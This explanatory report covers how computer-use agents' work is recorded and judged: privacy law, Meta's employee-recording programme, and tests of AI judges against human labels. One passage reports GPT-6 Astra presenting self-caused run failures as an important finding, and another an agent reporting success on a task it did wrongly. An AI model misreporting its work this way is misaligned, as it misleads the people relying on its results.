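Each kind of recording exposes different private information. A password usually appears on the screen as a row of dots, but a keystroke log contains the characters themselves. A screenshot can show a customer's address that nobody typed. The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, perhaps from a program that the recorder was not supposed to capture.

Filters often miss some private information. Fortune (2026) describes a pair of Meta's camera glasses, left on a bedside table, that recorded someone's partner without consent. Meta said it filtered footage before contractors reviewed it, but the contractors reported seeing users' credit card numbers.

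Removing names is harder in a screenshot than in text. A program can search text for known names, or for anything shaped like an email address, and replace each match with a neutral label. To do the same in a screenshot, it first has to find and read every word, including those in browser tabs and half-covered windows. A profile picture or a signature on a receipt can also identify someone.

The same name may also appear in many screenshots, and missing it once is enough to reveal it. If a filter catches a name 99% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches the name in all of 100 screenshots is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

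Even a recording without names can identify someone, since a company may have only one finance manager, for instance. Biometric Update reports that companies such as TypingDNA use typing and mouse movements for biometrics, so a log of keystrokes and their timing could also help identify a person.

Filtering can also remove the evidence a judge needs. If a black box covers the recipient's name, the judge can't tell whether the agent sent the receipts to the right person. Replacing each name with a consistent label, such as "Person 3", avoids this, but only if the filter recognises the same person every time.

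### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its US employees used their computers, under a program called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta said it wanted to improve its models at tasks they did poorly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. "Our models need real examples of how people actually use them," said Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson.

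Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time. These interventions are implicit feedback from a whole workforce. Stone said Meta would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Gmail was among the approved programs, so he suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work.

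Meta's click-tracking tool covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Meta told staff abroad, who did not have the software, that it would capture their emails and chats with American colleagues who did. The company said it was interested in how people used computers, not in the content of their screens. One employee analysed the log files and concluded in a post that the tool also recorded web addresses, code changes and clipboard contents, and stored them unencrypted. Meta called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details.

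On June 2, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). The changes did not satisfy the programme's opponents, and more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap it (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their own replacements.

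On June 22, Meta announced that it was pausing the programme after an employee reported that all of Meta's staff could access data from the recordings. According to Reuters' account, carried by MyJoyOnline, the exposed material included "private conversations" and "people & performance data". Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

Bosworth later explained that a researcher working with the data had put a processed version in the wrong place, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*. He said that very few people had access to the data and called it "quite secure". But restricting access to the original recordings doesn't protect copies made for research, so each copy needs its own controls.

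Twenty-six employees sued over Meta's layoffs in July, alleging that the company used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose whom to lay off (Fortune, 2026). If true, this would contradict what Stone had said. The claim is unproven, but it shows why a company's promise about how it will use recordings needs some outside check.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

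### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people, whether they are workers or customers. The main duties are as follows:

- **A legal basis:** Article 6 lists six, including consent and the company's "legitimate interests". Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when an employer is asking. A company that relies on legitimate interests must show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interests.
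- **Limits on purpose, amount and time:** Under Article 5, a company must collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary.
- **Sensitive data:** Article 9 prohibits using data about matters such as health, religion or union membership unless a specific exception applies. A screenshot can pick these up by accident.
- **Information and deletion:** People have a right to know what a company collects about them, and in many cases to have it deleted.
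- **An impact assessment:** Article 35 requires a company to assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that feeding an employee's chats into an AI model was incompatible with the reason Meta had collected them. Meta told staff that it had separated its recordings of their work from identifying information and so could not find or delete any one person's data. But if the messages still contain names, the data is still personal, and separating it this way only makes it harder to delete.

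Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies in Europe, has already investigated AI training. The Irish Examiner's *Google's AI Data Privacy practices probed by Irish regulator* describes a 2024 inquiry into whether Google did an impact assessment before using Europeans' data in its PaLM 2 model. In 2025, the commission began examining whether X had lawfully trained its Grok models on people's public posts, which are much less private than a recording of someone's screen.

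National employment law can be stricter still. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The federal Wiretap Act restricts intercepting messages, but generally allows it if one party consents. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers and that states at most require employers to inform them. New York, for example, requires employers to give new hires written notice of monitoring. California goes somewhat further. Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies, who can ask to see the data held about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted.

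Recording customers can carry more legal risk than recording staff. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. In November 2025, a federal court let a lawsuit against Invoca proceed, whose software allegedly records people who call its clients. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) discusses the case and whether a software company can use such recordings to improve its own models. Courts have ruled both ways in such cases, so a developer can't assume that a client's permission covers the client's customers.

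A company also can't safely make up for missing permission by changing its terms later. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, warned in 2024 that quietly changing a privacy policy to allow AI training on data already collected could be unfair or deceptive.

### What agent providers' terms allow

Most people who use agents give permission through a provider's terms. At the end of 2025, three large providers had these rules on training:

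| Provider | Personal or free use | Business or paid use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and may then keep them for up to five years | Doesn't train on customers' content by default |
| OpenAI | May train on content unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on customers' content by default |
| Google (Gemini API) | May use content to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it | Doesn't use prompts or responses to improve its products |

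Providers revise these terms often, so a company should check the current version before giving an agent access to its files.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, if a user clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. Someone who meant only to complain about one reply might not expect that.

These rules also affect which data models learn from. If providers train on personal accounts but not business ones, their data will include far more holiday planning than payroll. An agent could then keep improving at the tasks its developer can see while making the same mistakes in office work.

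### Recording less

A developer can pay an opt-in panel of volunteers to be recorded, or study only people who have agreed to share their data, like the users in *UXBench*. A panel can be fairly small if its members do varied work. Bosworth said Meta had been collecting too much of the same thing, and that variety mattered "far more" than volume.

Volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than other people, or have less confidential jobs. Letting people pause the recording skews the sample further. Suppose 20% of office tasks involve confidential files, and people pause for nine in ten of them. Confidential tasks will then make up only about 2% of those recorded. Meta's exemptions would have had a similar effect, since they were available to employees who regularly handle sensitive information, according to Quartz (2026). A developer can give the remaining confidential tasks more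 weight, but this won't help if people recorded only the easy ones.

Another option is to invent a company, with its own inbox, receipts and staff channel, and record people working there. This exposes almost nobody's data, and a judge can inspect everything. The recordings in *AgentHorizon* used purpose-made accounts.

An invented office is usually too tidy. It lacks things like a folder of receipts that three people have each organised differently. Users' behaviour is also less informative because nobody depends on the work. For example, a volunteer has little reason to delete a staff-wide post when there are no real staff to read it.

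Documents from real jobs can make such tests more realistic. According to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI reportedly asked contractors to upload spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs after removing confidential material. This relies on contractors to recognise their former employers' secrets, and the files don't show how the work was done.

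Software can remove private material before a recording leaves the user's computer. It can record only approved programs, ignore password fields and blur notifications. It can also send a short description of an event instead of an image, such as "the user changed a total after one minute". In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information. Its weights are public, so a company can run it on its own machines.

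The developer's error counts will miss any errors in the material the filter removes. If the filter blocks messaging programs, no judge will see the post in the staff channel, and the agent will appear to cause fewer side effects than it does. One remedy is to also check recipients on the device and send only the result, such as "one intended recipient, one unexpected channel".

A developer can delete recordings soon after judging them, keeping only the verdict and perhaps a few cropped images that support it. This limits how much a leak can expose, if the deletion also covers researchers' copies. Deleting them doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the recordings.

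When recordings are kept only briefly, mistakes that people find quickly are easier to investigate than those found later. If the developer deletes recordings after 30 days and the finance manager discovers a broken formula at the end of the quarter, nobody can check how the agent made it. The developer also can't run a better judge on the deleted attempts. Keeping a small random sample for longer, with the permission of the people in it, would preserve some evidence of mistakes that take longer to find.

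## Testing a judge against people

A sample of attempts kept with permission also lets a developer test the judge. People and the judge each label the attempts, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. This is easy to get wrong, because people make mistakes too and a useless judge can agree with them most of the time.

### Collecting the labels

The sample should come from the agents and tasks that the judge will be used on, since a judge can accept too many of one agent's attempts and too few of another's. It also needs enough successes and failures. If an agent succeeds on one task in ten, 100 random attempts will contain only about ten successes, and each one that the judge rejects adds about ten percentage points to the judge's false negative rate. Getting 50 successes from that agent requires labeling about 500 attempts.

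At least two people should label each attempt without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. For CUAVerifierBench, a collection of labelled web attempts, Rosset and colleagues had annotators practise on ten attempts with known answers. Two people then labelled each of 106 attempts, and a third opinion broke any ties. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two to four people label each of 931 phone attempts. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion.

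The developer should measure how well people agree with one another before measuring the judge. If two careful people agree on only 80% of attempts, a judge that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as a third person would. Low agreement between people may also mean that the rubric is vague, in which case the developer should fix the rubric before concluding that the judge is inaccurate.

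### Allowing for agreement by chance

Suppose people label 100 attempts and find that 90 failed. A judge that outputs "fail" every time agrees with people on 90% of the attempts. The table compares it with a judge that evaluates each attempt.

| | Always says "fail" | Examines the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes it passes | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Failures it rejects | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 89% |
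| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |

Plain agreement puts the useless judge slightly ahead. Cohen's kappa corrects this by subtracting the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = judge's pass rate × people's pass rate + judge's fail rate × people's fail rate

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The judge that fails every attempt has a pass rate of 0 and a fail rate of 1, so its chance agreement is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9, or 0.9. Its actual agreement is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0. The other judge passes 17 attempts, 8 of them correctly. Its chance agreement is 0.17 × 0.1 + 0.83 × 0.9, or 0.764, and its kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) ÷ (1 − 0.764), or 0.53.

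Balanced accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight, however many there are of each:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes passed + share of failures rejected) ÷ 2

A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

Kappa depends on the share of attempts that succeed. If half of the 100 attempts had succeeded, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.70 with the same error rates. Kappas from different collections are therefore hard to compare. Kappa can also fall while agreement rises. When Rosset and colleagues' annotators saw the judge's verdicts, their agreement with one another on the outcome rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. They had marked more attempts as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

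Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it shows how well a judge can compare agents. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives the share of the real gap between two agents' success rates that the judge would report, as long as its error rates are the same for both agents. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 85% would report 70% of the gap.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested which measures predict how well a judge ranks agents. They combined six judging methods with five models and compared the rankings from these 30 judges with rankings from human labels. Judges with higher balanced accuracy produced rankings closer to the human ones (a correlation of 0.87). Plain accuracy predicted this about as well (0.89), probably because about half of the attempts had succeeded, while precision had no correlation with ranking quality (0.00). A judge can have high precision by passing only the most obvious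 successes. Such a judge is fine for choosing training examples but can badly underrate an agent whose successes are harder to recognise.

### How judges of web agents compare

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) was the first large test of this kind for web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents and agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed were failures.

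CUAVerifierBench followed in 2026 and labels the process and the outcome separately. The table gives the outcome results for the 106 web attempts. The Universal Verifier is Rosset and colleagues' own judge.

| Judge | Model it uses | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
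| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The published rates imply that about 17 of these attempts were successes and 89 were failures. WebJudge with o4-mini therefore passed about 15 successes and 36 failures, while the Universal Verifier passed about 12 successes and 7 failures. A developer choosing training examples would much prefer the Universal Verifier's set, even though it misses a few more successes.

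The false negative rates are rough because there are so few successes. If a judge rejects 5 of 17 successes, its true false negative rate could plausibly be from 13% to 53%. The difference in false positives is much too large to be due to chance.

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter. WebVoyager clearly improved, but WebJudge gained little because it rejected more successes as well as passing fewer failures. On another 140 attempts, labelled by Rosset and colleagues' staff, the same change cut WebVoyager's false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false negative rate from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

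Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage of their judge, the Universal Verifier, comes from its design. Their other tests suggest that the model matters too. On the 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier passed none of the failures when it ran on GPT-5.2, but 36% of them when it ran on GPT-4o. With GPT-4o it still had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager on the same model.

More elaborate judges aren't always more accurate. On phone tasks, Wang, Gu and colleagues tried a simple judge that received the instruction, the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots. It was up to 90.9% accurate, and none of the five more elaborate methods did significantly better with any of the models they tested. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower while processing about 20 times as much data. They didn't test the Universal Verifier, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Still,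 Rosset and colleagues' judge has 2,000 lines of prompts, and a developer should try something simple before building one like it.

Anyone who improves a judge by testing it repeatedly also needs a second set of attempts that were not used in the tuning. Rosset tested 32 versions of the Universal Verifier against the 140 attempts in three weeks, so the results on the 106 attempts are a fairer test. A single run can also be misleading, because the judge's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. When Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent continue the tuning, much of one apparent improvement turned out to be luck.

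### When the people are wrong

All these error rates depend on the human labels being correct. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and succeeds on 20, but people miss a mistake in 10 of the failures and label them successes. A perfect judge would reject those 10, so against the human labels it would appear to reject 10 of 30 successes, a false negative rate of 33%.

Something like this seems to have happened with the 106 web attempts. The annotators first labelled them without seeing the Universal Verifier's output, then read its verdicts and reasons and could change their labels.

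| Universal Verifier compared with people | Before people saw its reasons | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 62% | 35% |

Only the human labels differ between the two columns; the judge's verdicts are the same. The rates imply that people passed 29 attempts at first and 17 afterwards, while the judge passed 15. Individual annotators changed 34 of their outcome labels, about one in six. In 31 of those cases, they changed a pass to a fail, which agreed with the judge's verdict.

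Some of the changes were clearly corrections. In one task, an agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the filters properly and the annotator trusted the result, but the judge pointed out a cheaper car still visible in the list. In another, the agent found the names of the maps the user wanted but never included them in its answer. The same annotator admitted to sometimes "filling in gaps with 'likely true' background knowledge".

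But the annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation. They saw no opposing argument, and only one outcome label changed from agreeing with the judge to disagreeing with it. Rosset and colleagues used the later labels for their main comparison, which favours the Universal Verifier because the annotators never saw the reasons given by WebJudge or WebVoyager. Their claim that the judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other also depends on using the later labels. The judge's kappa against the original outcome labels was 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.57. The claim is better supported for process labels, where the judge's kappa was 0.43 and the annotators' was between 0.36 and 0.45.

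Experts miss things as well. Rosset and colleagues' expert rejected 8 attempts labelled as successes in *AgentRewardBench*. In one, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress advertisement whose picture was a screenshot from a phone.

A developer can reduce these problems by collecting independent labels first and keeping them. Someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the judge can then settle each disagreement between the judge and the people by pointing to evidence, such as the screenshot with the cheaper Porsche. That person should also check a random sample of cases where the two agreed, because a mistake they share won't show up as a disagreement. Reporting the judge's error rates against both the original and the final labels shows readers how much the review changed the results.

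### Pairing a good recording with the wrong instruction

Another way to get reliable labels is to create attempts whose correct verdict is known in advance. Lù and colleagues did this for *AgentHorizon*, released in October 2026. Professional annotators wrote two instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out both. Each recording should pass when judged against its own instruction and fail when judged against the other.

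For the receipts task, the second instruction might be to total the March receipts, send the spreadsheet to the finance manager and post it for the whole staff. A recording of someone doing this correctly becomes an example of an unwanted post when it is paired with the original instruction, which didn't ask for one. Nothing in the recording itself looks wrong. When the researchers hid the instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, passed about 99% of the recordings, including those that should have failed.

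The finished benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures. The researchers set aside 162 of these for developing judges and split the rest by difficulty, using three open models that each judged every example eight times. An example went into the harder group if no more than 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. These are some of the results for the 528 harder examples, with unusable answers counted as errors:

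| Judge | How it saw the attempt | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Looked things up with tools | 80.9% | 10% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Received everything at once | 68.6% | 19% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Looked things up with tools | 77.7% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Received everything at once | 77.4% | 15% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Looked things up with tools | 76.0% | 25% | 23% |
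| Qwen 3.6 27B | Looked things up with tools | 70.4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Received everything at once | 77.6% | 39% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Looked things up with tools | 46.8% | 68% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Received everything at once | 60.1% | 43% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 with tools did best, scoring 92.6% on the easier group. The models tested came out in spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

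Gemini with tools and Qwen without them had almost the same balanced accuracy, but Qwen passed nearly four times as many of the failures. Using Qwen to select training data would therefore let in many more bad examples, though Gemini would throw away a third of the good ones.

Tools let a judge search the action log and open any screenshot at full size. A judge without tools received everything at once, with small versions of all the screenshots, up to about 300. Tools helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made little difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro and hurt Qwen and Gemma. One likely reason is that some models barely used them. A typical attempt had more than a hundred screenshots. GPT-5.5 opened about 12 per attempt, while Gemma 4 31B opened one. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the score. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6% with one such program and 51.2% with another.

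The judges also had to name the type of failure, and they were far worse at identifying side effects than other types. GPT-5.5 rejected the attempt and named the right type for 77.7% of critical mistakes (failures of the main goal) and 72.9% of misunderstandings, but only 24.1% of side effects. No other judge with tools identified more than 12.1% of side effects.

GPT-5.5 still rejected at least 77 of the 107 side effects in the harder examples, usually under another label. It passed only 30 of the 301 failures in that group, so 77 is the minimum even if all 30 were side effects. The wrong label can still cause trouble. In the researchers' scheme, a quick correction can fix a misunderstanding, while a side effect may take a lot of cleaning up. A developer who reads only the label might leave a leaked file where it is.

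Other judges missed side effects entirely. In one example using the project-management tool Trello and the messaging program Slack, the recording included a message sent to an all-staff channel where it didn't belong. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the attempt, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Even this method doesn't guarantee correct labels. Although the annotators knew exactly what to do, reviewers couldn't resolve doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings and didn't use them as examples of success. Some of the remaining labels look debatable. Claude Opus 4.7 judged one attempt a failure because a copy of some code was in the program's default folder instead of the folder named in the instruction. The reference label is "success", but a user who looked in the named folder might disagree. Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed.

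The benchmark also tests only one kind of failure, in which someone competently does a slightly different task. Real agents get stuck in loops, crash or give up halfway, so a developer can't use these error rates to correct the success rate of their own agent. The recordings are also expensive, because each took about seven hours of human work to make and review. GPT-5.5 judged each one for about 40 cents.

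### Judging every step

Judging each step takes people even more time. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 305 computer tasks into subgoals, about nine per task, that an agent has to complete in order. For every step of an attempt, annotators recorded which subgoal the step was for, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. This took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total.

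A reviewer labelled each attempt before seeing the annotator's labels, and the software then highlighted the differences for them to discuss. Their independent labels agreed very closely, with kappas from 0.85 to 0.99. Asking about a single step probably improves agreement, since it leaves less to interpret than asking whether a whole attempt succeeded.

The researchers then gave three OpenAI models the same job. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that a judge gains little by always choosing the more common answer. The table shows results for the largest and smallest models, both using as much reasoning as possible.

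| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| **Cost of judging all 305 tasks** | | $249.60 | $15.45 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good as a second person at deciding whether a step completed a subgoal, and it cost about 82 cents per task. Luna did nearly as well for about 5 cents. Sol's main advantage is in judging progress, so a developer who only wants to know how far the agent got through the subgoals can use Luna.

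Neither model was good at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People judged the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases. Sol did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and only 5.1% with the most reasoning. A process score based on these verdicts would penalise agents for obstacles they could not have avoided.

Step-by-step judging can reveal wasted steps that judging only the result would miss. In one task, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

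### Letting people grade their own kind of work

People usually need no special expertise to tell whether a subgoal is complete, but they do need it to judge a research plan. Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

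In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who had never run such an experiment could easily have believed it.

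*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks. These are a few tasks from one organisation, but the graders know what the work is for and would have to use it.

A developer might want to replace graders like these with a model. If the model rated its own output above better human work, it could score the agent too highly, and the developer might conclude that the agent now does better work than the staff.

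Two studies found little sign of such favouritism. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' phone tests, a Qwen judge was harsher on failed attempts by a Qwen agent, and a GPT-5 mini judge showed no clear bias towards its own family. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked four Claude models above itself, though this is weaker evidence because human judges might have ranked Sol even lower. But those judges were checking whether an agent had done something specific, which depends less on taste than judging a research plan or a chart does.

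A developer can test for this bias by collecting pairs in which experts agree that a person's version is better than the agent's. The developer shows the judge both versions without identifying who made them, and in both orders in case it favours whichever comes first. If the judge keeps choosing the agent's version, people should continue grading that kind of work.

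## Combining the signals into one verdict

Even a judge that agrees well with people uses only some of the evidence. Users' comments and actions can reveal problems it misses, but a developer who collects all these signals gets several scores for each attempt and must combine them into one verdict. The effort is worthwhile only if the signals reveal different problems.

### What each source notices

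*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of finding faults in AI-made websites. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, each built 100 imitations of real sites. Twenty-four people tried one task on each of 15 sites while a browser extension recorded their screens, then watched their recordings and wrote comments about what had gone wrong. A Gemini model also looked for problems in the recordings, such as moments when someone seemed confused. Separately, an agent tried tasks on the sites and reported problems, and a coding agent read the sites' code without running it.

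The last two columns of the table show how many tasks an agent could complete on new websites after the researchers trained the models on each kind of criticism.

| Source of criticism | Problems reported | Most common subject | Tasks completed, Qwen | Tasks completed, Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| Written comments | 341 | Filters and sorting (24.8%) | 86.4% | 75.5% |
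| Recordings of people | 585 | Search and results (26.5%) | 90.8% | 84.8% |
| An agent's trial | 544 | Search and results (22.8%) | 89.7% | 82.6% |
| Code inspection | 2,979 | Products and listings (18.4%) | 83.2% | 71.7% |

The written comments and the recordings came from the same sessions but differed in emphasis. Shopping carts and checkout made up 19.6% of the comments but 9.1% of the problems found in the recordings. Li and colleagues did not count how many individual problems two sources shared, so the overlap could be larger than these percentages suggest. The large total for code inspection includes faults that a user might never encounter.

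To turn the criticism into training examples, the researchers had a coding agent fix the sites using criticism from one source at a time. A fixed site doesn't show a model how to build a good one from scratch, so they also edited the record of how the model had built the original. They changed the step that last wrote each piece of faulty code so that it wrote the corrected code instead. If a fix added a "no results" message to a search page, for example, the edited record showed the model including that message from the start. They replayed each edited record to confirm that it produced the fixed site, then trained a separate copy of each model on the records from each source.

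Recordings gave the best results for both models, but the evidence is weak. The test had 184 tasks on 14 websites, or about 13 per website. Training on recordings added 13 completed tasks for Qwen and 11 for Inkling, so either gain could have come from a single site working instead of crashing. Recordings beat the agent's trial by only two tasks for Qwen and four for Inkling.

People also compared pairs of sites without knowing which model had made them. On the Elo scale, the models trained on recordings scored 1014 (Qwen) and 1023 (Inkling), compared with 1007 and 997 for the original models and 982 and 974 for those trained on code inspection. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so 400 votes weren't enough to tell which source is best. The leads of 7 and 26 points over the original models correspond to winning about 51% and 54% of the time. The real differences could be larger, because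 every model started at 1000 and its score could move by no more than 4 points per vote.

Code inspection had matched or beaten every other source at fixing the existing sites, but training on it produced the lowest-rated models. A signal that helps repair one piece of work may therefore work poorly for training.

### Does combining signals help?

Li and colleagues did not train a model on all four sources together, so their results don't show whether combining them would work better. The few studies that test this directly mostly favour combining sources, but even fewer include what users did with the work.

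Sun and colleagues tested their judge on phone tasks with and without access to stored data. It accepted 19 of 33 successful attempts when it could see only the screen, and 29 when it could also read files and databases. In both cases, it wrongly accepted 3 of the 41 failed attempts.

In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to build websites, using a score for how a site looked in a screenshot, a score from an agent that tried to use the site, or the sum of the two. Before training, the model's sites passed 38.9% of functional tests. Training on the screenshot score alone raised this to 40.2%, on the agent's score alone to 40.4%, and on the sum to 45.4%. The sum also produced the best-looking sites.

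Coding studies report similar gains. In *R2E-Gym* (2025), an agent made up to 26 attempts at each software problem, and a judge chose one. The share of problems solved levelled off at about 43% when the judge used only automated tests or only a model's score, but reached 51% when it used both. Tests show whether code runs correctly but often can't separate two attempts that both pass. A model can rank those attempts, though the agent's own account of its work may bias the ranking. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also found that tests and rubrics together could beat either alone.

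For user actions, the best evidence comes from web search. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) predicted how people rated the AI-written summaries above their search results. Across 554 searches, the best method that used only the query and the summary had a correlation of 0.33 with users' ratings. The same underlying model reached 0.41 when it also had data on how long people looked at the summary, what they clicked and what they searched for next. A correlation of 0.41 still leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

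In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a score for whether a user's reply sounded satisfied with any correction the reply contained. Agents needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn simulated users' preferences from both signals, compared with 14.1 from the satisfaction score alone and 29.7 from corrections alone.

None of these studies combined comments, screenshots and user actions to judge office work. A developer who wants to combine them has to choose a rule for doing so and test it on labelled attempts.

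### Averaging the scores

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

combined score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Each signal's weight should reflect its reliability. With equal weights, inaccurate judges can cancel out accurate ones, as *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) points out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 33 judges to choose among a model's answers, and unequal weights raised the success rate by up to 11.2 percentage points. That gain is close to a best case, because the researchers used known correct answers to set the weights.

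Averaging the signals gives the receipts attempt far too high a score. Suppose its process score is 0.875, the finance manager gives the spreadsheet four stars out of five (0.8), and nobody edits it (1). With equal weights, the average is (0.875 + 0.8 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.89, even though the file went to the whole staff.

Changing the weights can't fix this, because a weighted average is never lower than its lowest score, which here is 0.8. Adding a side-effect score of 0 with equal weights lowers the average only to 0.67. The side-effect score would need about 44% of the total weight to bring the average below 0.5. Every attempt without side effects would then score at least about 0.44, however poor the work was.

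### Letting one failure decide

A veto avoids this problem by failing the attempt outright, like the hard gate that Shi and colleagues recommend for scripts. For the receipts task, a developer might veto any attempt that sends the file to an unintended recipient or gets a total wrong.

Sun and colleagues mark each requirement as hard or soft, and one unmet hard requirement fails the task. In one case, an agent had to record a single video but recorded three clips and reported success. Two other judges passed the attempt, but Sun and colleagues' judge found the extra clips in the phone's media storage and failed it.

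Adding vetoes also increases false alarms. If five veto checks each wrongly reject 5% of good attempts, and their errors are independent, only about 77% (0.95⁵) of good attempts will pass. Sun and colleagues found that their judge accepted fewer successful attempts as the number of hard requirements grew.

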